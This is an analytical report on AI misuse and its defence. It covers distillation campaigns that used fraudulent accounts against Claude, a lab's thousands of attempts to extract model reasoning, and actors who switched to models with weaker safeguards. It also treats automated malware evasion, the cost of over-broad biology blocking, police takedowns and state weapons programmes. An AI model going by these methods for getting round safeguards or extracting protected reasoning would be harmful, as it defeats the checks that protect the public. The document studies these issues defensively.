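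Some misuse looks ordinary even to a host that can read everything. The studio behind the fake dating apps gave Claude instructions that resembled those of a legitimate role-play service. No single conversation revealed that users were paying to talk to a machine they believed was a person.

Stolen API keys also let an actor pass as a paying customer. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

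### One fix for every user

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within about three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier covered all Fable 5 users, who didn't have to install anything. By comparison, the median time to fix critical software flaws in Verizon's data was 43 days.

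The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and an attacker can look for others. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different method of extracting the model's reasoning. This reasoning is especially valuable for training. The vast majority of the requests failed, but the laboratory used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Even a success rate of 0.1 percent would have given it 12 working methods.

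Anthropic could at least see that search, because it took place on Anthropic's own servers. Malware writers, by contrast, can test their malware privately against a copy of the victim's antivirus software. The Russian spies who used Claude had automated this work, with AI agents that checked whether security products detected their malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could, at least in theory, now get past new detections faster than defenders develop them. AI may therefore weaken one of the main advantages that hacking victims have had, while giving the AI provider a new chance to interrupt the attack.

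Anthropic has also tried to make stolen answers less valuable. Claude now summarizes its reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek still found a way to recover full reasoning that Anthropic had tried to withhold. Anthropic added another protection with Fable 5.1, but it covers only new API accounts. A change like this can reach every account at once, including fraudulent ones that nobody has identified, but it works only until somebody finds a way around it.

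### Bans and the distillation campaigns

Illicit distillation is the best-measured contest between an AI company and the actors it bans, though most of the measurements come from Anthropic itself. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The table shows Anthropic's figures and the daily averages calculated from them.

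| Company | Disclosed | Period covered | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | June | April 22–June 5 | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
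| Moonshot | September | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign averaged enough exchanges from May to July to match the February total for all three laboratories about every ten days. The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together, but comparing them suggests that the campaign grew. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June figure took place after April, that leaves about 122 million of the May-to-July exchanges for the eight weeks from June 6 to the end of July. That is 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate.

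Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic could have learned over the summer that accounts it hadn't connected to Alibaba belonged to the same campaign. Both explanations are bad for the defender, because the campaign was either growing despite the bans or much larger than Anthropic had realized.

Alibaba worked mainly through two pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to the second. Companies that resell access plan for such losses. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. In the race formula, the chance of getting back in after a ban was close to 100 percent.

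A laboratory may not need accounts to collect a model's answers. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax, which Anthropic had already exposed in February, had set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that it was meant to collect their answers.

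Bans reduce the amount of data taken, but probably not by enough to keep distillation from working. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Suppose that 16 million exchanges are enough to improve a model noticeably. To keep Alibaba below that number from May to July, Anthropic would have had to block nearly 90 percent of the traffic it later counted.

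Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. If so, the campaign probably achieved at least part of its goal. It is much harder to tell how much Claude's answers improved the models, since Alibaba also has its own researchers and data.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June accusation, according to the agency's story on Euronext. Chen and Zhang (2026) also got no reply from the company for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, their article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. His point about Anthropic's motives is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.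 The Chinese government has also rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

Anthropic has an interest in the dispute. It competes with these companies, and in a June letter to two senators, it asked Congress to penalize them and tighten their access to advanced chips. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* points out that music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on their lyrics without a license. This is a reason to want someone outside the company to check the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

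Governments have not yet given bans much legal support. In an April 2026 memo, the White House warned foreign companies about large-scale distillation, and Anthropic claims that Alibaba continued anyway, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. US export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

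### Stopped or only displaced?

A defender can drive an actor away without making it give up. Criminologists call this displacement, and the defender can mistake it for success. Suppose 100 campaigns each have a 30 percent chance of reaching their goals with one company's best model. After the company improves its safeguards, 60 campaigns give up, 30 move to another model that gives them a 20 percent chance, and 10 get back in unnoticed with the same 30 percent chance as before.

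The company sees 90 of the 100 campaigns disappear. The expected number of successful campaigns falls by 70 percent, from 30 to 9. If all 90 had moved to the other model, the number would have fallen by only 30 percent, to 21, but the company's logs would have looked the same.

Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills is a clear case of displacement. Fable has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's other public models, and these safeguards degraded Zhipu's results until it gave up on Fable. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used the other company's model to solve hacking challenges and Opus mainly to grade the solutions.

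Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable, but Zhipu still got material for its next model, GLM-5.3. That open-weight model later turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's test. It is unclear how much of that ability came from distillation, so the displacement may still have made a difference.

The bird flu researcher lost more by being displaced, because Anthropic's classifiers kept their thousands of messages on its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, neither of which can do expert-level biology. The stakes were high because these viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, though they don't yet spread efficiently between people.

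The classifiers limited Claude's help but did not stop the research, which had a credible institution behind it. The plan was still at a very early stage, though the research group probably had physical samples of the viruses. Anthropic couldn't see whether the researcher was using other companies' models for the harder questions.

This protection will last only while the less protected models remain weak. If next year's cheapest model is as good at biology as this year's best, Anthropic will have to give it the same safeguards or the restriction will lose most of its value. Zhipu didn't have to wait, because a comparably strong model with weaker safeguards was already available elsewhere.

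Withholding a model avoids some of these problems, since the provider doesn't have to recognize misuse. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. The criminals who were after an unreleased Claude model never reached it. But withholding a model protects the public only until another company releases something similar, and open-weight models now follow the best closed ones within months.

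Companies can respond to displacement by warning each other, so that the actor's next provider can look for the same people. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, and in some cases those companies' observations helped it identify the laboratories behind the accounts. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation. Anthropic believes antitrust rules make this harder.

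No public count seems to exist of the campaigns that such warnings have stopped. Zhipu was still able to move to another US company's model, which suggests that the warnings are not yet enough. Warnings about accounts and internet addresses also go out of date when the actor replaces them. A warning about the organization behind them should last longer, which is one reason for Anthropic to trace fraudulent accounts to a laboratory instead of banning them one at a time.

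### How long takedowns last

Police have years of experience with criminals who come back, and researchers have measured the results of police action most carefully for *booters*. For as little as a few dollars a month, these websites rent out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which overwhelm a server or home connection with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of booter seizures using millions of attack records and the traffic that still arrived at the seized addresses. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of an FBI takedown using data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers.

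The evidence on other criminal services is thinner. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) discusses Operation Tovar, an international action against Gameover Zeus, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that spread the Cryptolocker ransomware. The most prominent recent takedown was Operation Cronos, which targeted the LockBit gang. Trend Micro, a security company, attributes 25 to 33 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit.

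| Target | Action | Did it come back? | What happened to attacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 booter sites | Seizure, December 2018 | At least one, quickly | Fell for a few weeks |
| 49 booter domains | Seizure, December 2022 | More than half, after a median of one day | Fell 20–40%, for about six weeks at most |
| 13 booter domains | Seizure, May 2023 | All, after a median of two days | Hardly changed |
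| Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker | Operation Tovar | Not by 2017 | Other ransomware followed |
| LockBit | Operation Cronos, February 2024 | Yes, within days | Kept rising as rivals took over |

Vu and colleagues found that the booters that returned had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, even though the new sites closely resembled the old ones. Attacks still recovered, probably because customers went to other booters. The first wave of takedowns had removed only about half of those then operating.

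A takedown can therefore ruin one seller without doing much lasting damage to the trade. The same could happen when an AI company bans a reseller with a dozen customers. To find out whether the ban worked, the company would need to know whether the reseller returned and what happened to the customers.

The seizures had some longer-lasting effects. Discussions on underground forums suggested that users felt less safe and that some operators had left the market. British police had helped create this distrust by running fake booters, which warned people after they registered.

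A much cheaper measure worked for longer than the seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries continued to rise, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements stopped. The advertisements may have worked for longer largely because they kept up the pressure for months, whereas a seizure happens once.

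LockBit recovered only partially. The gang relaunched within days, according to GI-TOC, which researches organized crime. *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*, by the security company Intel 471, reported that LockBit was still operating after police struck again in May 2024, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) reported that the gang continued to develop its software. But Trend Micro concluded from the gang's activity after the first takedown that the damage was significant, although LockBit claimed otherwise.

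Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered* describes the LockBit takedown as having a lasting impact on the ransomware economy, but the consultancy S-RM (2025) points out that attacks kept increasing and that the Akira, Play and RansomHub gangs quickly took LockBit's market share. Both can be right if the takedown changed which gangs dominate without reducing the number of victims. S-RM still sees value in takedowns, because rebuilding is expensive and a gang attacks fewer people while it is offline.

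The effects of police action are hard to measure. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues assess five types of police intervention using the victims that gangs name on their websites, but a gang that wants to appear unharmed after a takedown has a reason to pad its list. Police disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023, and security researchers saw a "big drop" in attacks the next month, but Duo cautions that public data is too limited to connect such changes directly to police action.

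An AI provider's ban is usually weaker than these takedowns. Police can arrest people and seize their servers, money and customer records, while a provider can generally close only the accounts on its own service. The virology platform's operator was back within days, much like the booters and LockBit. But a provider can ban someone again the next day without a warrant or another country's help, so it can more easily keep disrupting a campaign.

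### What defense costs other people

A defender can always block more misuse by also blocking more legitimate use. Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier will stop more honest users than malicious ones. If 100 of every million sessions are misuse, a classifier that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 99 harmful sessions and almost 10,000 harmless ones. The new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique also flags harmless coding requests more often.

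Safeguards have restricted legitimate use especially heavily in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026, two months after the launch, an update reduced these fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing. Anthropic was therefore later willing to allow most of what the original classifier had blocked.

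Even after the update, Fable 5 doesn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so Anthropic considers it unusable for professional biology research. Some of the scientists who can't use it are presumably working on vaccines and treatments for the diseases that make these questions dangerous.

Broad blocking also makes a model harder for outsiders to check. Several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

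Hiding a safeguard helps defenders because an actor who doesn't know about it can't easily test ways around it, but honest users may get worse answers without knowing why. Fable 5 originally had a hidden restriction on help with developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

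Defenders can also ban the wrong people. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, for all kinds of violations, and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the number of appeals. These figures don't measure the true error rate, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and Anthropic judges its own decisions.

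Better classifiers won't remove all of these drawbacks. In two cases, researchers used Claude to design new venom compounds and toxins, with little interference from the biology classifier. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The researchers' work could lead to painkillers as well as poisons, and text alone often doesn't show which a researcher wants. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users.

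That approach would block fewer honest scientists, but they would have to give up some privacy. Anthropic considers it necessary to retain data and check users' accounts and institutions. When it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can already require proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it.

The distillation cases show how much a provider can learn about people who never chose to use its models. DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including requests from an IT worker handling data from a Russian government agency linked to the defense ministry. Anthropic's investigators found working passwords for a government database in the worker's requests. Other forwarded requests contained the names, email addresses and company data of ordinary users.

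Retaining no data protects a service's customers from this kind of exposure, but it also prevented Anthropic's investigators from examining what the scientists on the virology platform had done.

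## Do states succeed more often than other actors?

A government can be much more likely than an amateur to succeed in using the same answer from an AI model, because it can pass the answer to a staffed laboratory while the amateur has to do the work alone. Governments have a far better record than other actors with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In hacking, the gap is smaller and harder to measure, partly because spies and criminals rarely have the same goals.

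### Nuclear weapons

Bleek (2017) reports in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* that since the late 1930s, about 31 countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons, and ten of them (32 percent) have acquired weapons they could deliver. The success rate is nearly twice as high among countries that launched a weapons program, but summaries of the paper give different counts of those countries. The summary on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center gives 17, for a rate of 59 percent, while a reprint from June 2017 gives 16, for a rate of 63 percent.

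Adding or removing one country hardly changes the success rate, but changing the definition of a program can. For example, Australia took part in Britain's nuclear program in the 1950s without having its own, and Egypt had nuclear ambitions that never became a real program. Start and end dates are also ambiguous. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) criticizes researchers for rarely checking whether their findings hold with different dates.

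Some countries, such as Sweden and Switzerland, decided they didn't want a nuclear bomb and gave up their plans. Iraq kept trying until bombing, war and inspections ended its program. If we leave out the countries that chose to stop, a determined government's odds look better than 59 percent. Every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Later projects did worse even though much of the technology was decades old by then, so technical difficulty was probably not the main obstacle.

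No non-state group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The best-known groups that tried are al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. Two failures are weak evidence on their own, since they fit any true success rate up to 84 percent. A better reason to expect such groups to fail is that producing the nuclear material takes large industrial plants, which are expensive and hard to hide.

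### Chemical and biological weapons

The Soviet Union succeeded in making biological weapons, but it is much less clear what the government gained from them. The country worked on them from the 1920s until its collapse, and from 1975 this violated a treaty it had joined. At its peak, the program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. But nobody has shown that Soviet forces ever used these weapons in a war, and the weapons couldn't deter anyone while they were secret.

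Aum had far more resources than most private groups. US Senate investigators estimated in 1995 that it had about $1 billion and tens of thousands of followers, and it recruited science graduates. From 1990, it repeatedly sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from these attacks. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

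The cult's chemists did better. They made the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more went to hospital. The cult's leaders apparently hoped the subway attack would head off a police raid, but the raids began two days later. On the five levels, the attack had a terrible effect but did not achieve its goal.

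Attack databases suggest that non-state groups rarely cause mass casualties with biological weapons. Derrick Tin, Pardis Sabeti and Gregory Ciottone (2022) found 33 biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. Most of the injuries came from a 1984 case in which followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town and made 751 people ill. They wanted to keep voters at home to win a county election, but the plan failed.

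The same database lists only one biological attack in Japan, although Aum made several attempts there. Failed attempts are easy to miss, so the real success rate is probably even lower than the database implies. POICN, a database started at the University of Maryland, also covers plots and attempts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It is therefore closer to a full list of attempts, but it still includes only those that were discovered.

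| Actor | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet government | Tens of thousands of staff over several decades | Biological weapons, with no proven use in war |
| Aum, biological | Ample money, few trained biologists, about five years | No known deaths |
| Aum, chemical | Trained chemists and a purpose-built plant | Two mass attacks, then the group's collapse |
| Rajneesh's followers | A small laboratory at their commune | 751 people ill, but no election victory |
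| Sender of the 2001 anthrax letters | A US Army laboratory, according to the FBI | Five deaths |

The anthrax letters are hard to classify as a state or non-state attack. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefense scientist had sent them, but he died before any trial, and a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one of the deadliest non-state biological attacks on record depended on a government's training and equipment.

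### Time, skill and freedom from arrest

Aum had plenty of money, so its failures must have had other causes. A government can usually work on a weapon for as long as it likes without fear of its own police. If a project takes seven years and the police have a 20 percent chance of ending it each year, it will finish only 21 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if the yearly chance is 5 percent.

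Aum was unusually lucky not to be caught sooner. Its members murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son in 1989, but the police didn't solve the case until 1995. A less lucky group might have been stopped before it made sarin.

The jihadist group Islamic State gained some of a government's advantages by seizing territory. While it held the Iraqi city of Mosul, it could use the university's laboratories and had no police to fear. It made mustard agent there and carried out dozens of chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria. The attacks declined after Iraqi forces surrounded the city. A group that governs a city or has a government's protection belongs somewhere between a state and an ordinary terrorist group.

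Governments can also hire people with tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is learned by doing and hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this term lumps easy skills together with hard ones. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual covers. They think the simplest path to biological misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it.

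Aum's record supports their distinction more than their conclusion. The man who led its biological work had graduate training in biology, but that work still failed. The cult probably lacked the harder kind of judgment. But this was one group in the 1990s, and another might avoid its mistakes. In a 2011 study of the cult, Richard Danzig and his coauthors compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette. Most of Aum's attempts harmed nobody, but a few killed people.

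Experts and money don't guarantee success for governments either. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy and poor management kept the Soviet program from getting full value from its scientists. Tacit knowledge often belongs to a team, and its members can't share it if they aren't able to talk to each other.

### What 832 banned accounts show about skill

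Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so AI could narrow the gap between states and other actors more easily in hacking than in weapons work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest public dataset on this question, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

These were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for such misuse in that period. The team chose accounts with enough detail to match the users' activity to MITRE ATT&CK techniques, so the sample probably leaves out many people who gave up after a few requests.

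The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the intended harm, and the observed or potential impact. A hypothetical user with 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact would score 60, whereas multiplying would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that defenders would still notice someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. They state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

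The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks those users had already entered. We can't tell from either explanation whether a larger share of attacks worked. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 but broke into only a handful of its targets.

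Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques an actor used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27. How actors used the model mattered more. The 54 who used it to move between machines inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

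Skill may still affect success. The score gives points for the model's contribution, and a skilled hacker may need less help. That alone could weaken the correlation, even if skilled hackers succeeded far more often than amateurs. The best hackers may also be missing from the sample because they avoided detection.

### Has intent replaced sophistication?

In September 2026, Anthropic went further and wrote that the main difference between state-sponsored hackers and smaller criminal groups is "no longer sophistication but intent". It argued that AI now does the work that once required a large, skilled team, so anyone with a motive can run the kind of campaign that only a government could before.

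Some of its cases support this. The lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented weakness in website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. The group in Changsha that included two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. A few years ago, most analysts would have taken either achievement as a sign of a well-funded team.

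The table below roughly compares the results of the fifteen disclosed campaigns discussed earlier. The state or state-backed actors are the Russian spies, GTG-1002, the two North Korean groups and the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform. The actors with unclear ties to a state are the Changsha group, the Chinese intruder in Vietnam, the weapons cell in Yemen and the fake consulting firm.

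| Type of actor | Campaigns | Reached effect or goal | Reached goal, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or state-backed | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Non-state | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Unclear | 4 | 2 | 0 |

State-linked actors reached at least the level of effect in 80 percent of cases and non-state actors in 83 percent, so there is no sign of a state advantage at that level. States reached their goals somewhat more often, but one different outcome would change either group's rate by at least 17 points. The cases were also selected for being notable, which leaves out most amateurs who fail.

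The actors' tasks also differed in difficulty. The Russian spies wanted information from particular people. To reach some of these people, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi and looked for guests with links to Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could steal from any company that had left something exposed. When criminals wanted one specific thing, the unreleased Claude model, they failed. If states succeed about as often as other actors, but at harder tasks, they are probably more capable.

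Part of the leveling also happened before AI, since the Cl0p gang was already using unknown software flaws in 2021.

Stealing cryptocurrency is one of the few goals that a government and ordinary criminals share. Chainalysis estimated that thieves took about $3.4 billion in 2025 and that North Korea's hackers took about $2 billion of it, mostly in a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Such a large share for one small country suggests that a protected, well-organized team still has an advantage even when everyone can buy similar tools. However, these figures are amounts stolen, and nobody knows how many attempts either side made.

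State backing also helps after a break-in. A government can use stolen drone designs or a diplomat's emails, which a lone hacker might only be able to sell or publish. It can also shelter the hackers from arrest and pay them through months without results. Anthropic's claim is most convincing for breaking in and copying data, where AI replaces labor, and less convincing for these advantages of state backing.

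### When novices tried it in a laboratory

AI models are very good at answering biology questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.

Novices can use some of this ability in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. But a blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the novices' accuracy as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so they still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

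Laboratory work was much harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly gave about half of them internet access only. The others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

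The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters, who expected success rates of about 12 percent without AI and 27 percent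 with it.

Other results from the trial point to a small benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

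Some participants failed because they used the wrong materials, not only because they lacked lab skills. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded, which suggested that most failures happened at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

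The models had often given them bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded 41 percent of the time, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the trial's result holds for today's models. There seems to be no public laboratory trial that tests them.

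In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to hide. Hong and colleagues also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

### Who gains most from AI in physical work?

The laboratory results don't contradict Anthropic's claim, because that claim is about hacking. Physical work leaves much more for people to do themselves, as with the weapons projects discussed earlier. In 2025, Indian police investigated a doctor and others suspected of using chatbots to research the poison ricin and planning to make it with kitchen utensils. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped.

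The same article quotes Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, who thinks AI amplifies existing expertise. Experts regard organizations that already have laboratories and trained scientists as the more immediate risk. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases fit that description better than that of a lone amateur.

Whether AI narrows the gap between states and novices depends partly on how we measure it. Suppose a project has a planning stage and a laboratory stage. A state passes the first 95 percent of the time and the second 70 percent, while a novice passes them 20 percent and 5 percent of the time. The state's chance of success is about 67 percent and the novice's is 1 percent. If AI made planning perfect for both, their chances would be 70 and 5 percent. The state would then be 14 times as likely as the novice to succeed, down from 67 times, but its lead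 would still be about 65 percentage points.

These figures are invented, and they assume AI is no help in the laboratory, which the trial doesn't show. But they illustrate how people can agree on what AI does and still disagree about whether it narrows the gap between amateurs and states. The increase from 1 to 5 percent matters most to someone worried about many amateurs, while a government watching one hostile state would see little change.

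AI could also extend what experts can do. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots such as Claude have so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to Enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data, which can already design viruses that don't exist in nature. Someone still has to make and test those designs, so people who already have a good laboratory will probably benefit first.

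## How can a probability be estimated for a new campaign?

An analyst can estimate a new campaign's chance of reaching its goal by starting with the outcomes of similar past campaigns and adjusting for how this one differs. The analyst can also split the campaign into stages and multiply the chances of passing each one. Trying both methods is useful because a large gap between the two estimates usually means that one contains a mistake.

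### Starting from past cases

The past cases should be counted in the same unit as the new campaign and judged by the same level of success. Insurgents clearly won 36 percent of the finished wars that RAND studied, and terrorist groups achieved 7 percent of the objectives that Abrahms counted, but neither figure gives the chance that a fraud ring steals some money.

A base rate is easiest to adjust when expressed as odds. A base rate of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. If a feature of the new campaign, such as a safe haven, was twice as common among past successes as among past failures, the odds double to 2 to 4, or 33 percent. A second feature of the same strength, such as a state sponsor, would double them again to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. But campaigns with a safe haven often had a state sponsor too, so the second doubling would be too large.

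The choice of reference class often affects the estimate more than any adjustment does. If two reasonable classes give 7 and 36 percent, the analyst should report that range instead of fine-tuning one of the figures. If a class contains no successes, the estimate should still be above zero, because 0 successes in 20 cases is consistent with any true rate up to about 17 percent.

### Multiplying along the five levels

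The second method multiplies five probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(goal) = P(access) × P(bypass | access) × P(assistance | bypass) × P(effect | assistance) × P(goal | effect)

The analyst can use different evidence for each stage, such as expert tests to estimate the chance of bypass and ransom payments to estimate the chance that an extortionist achieves their goal. But all five figures have to describe whole campaigns rather than single requests.

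Actors who pass an early stage also tend to be better than average at the next one. Suppose half of all actors are skilled and pass each of two stages 80 percent of the time, while the other half pass each 20 percent of the time. The average pass rate across all actors is 50 percent at each stage, and multiplying those averages gives a 25 percent chance of passing both. In fact, 34 percent pass both, because most of those who reach the second stage are skilled.

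Small errors also compound when the stage probabilities are multiplied. Five stages with a 50 percent chance of success each give an overall chance of about 3 percent, while five at 60 percent give about 8 percent. An analyst who slightly underestimates the chance of success at every stage can make a real danger look negligible.

The formula also leaves out campaigns that succeed without the AI system, so an estimate of the campaign's overall chance of success has to add the chance that it succeeds another way.

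### A model of ransomware attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines past cases with a chain of stages. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

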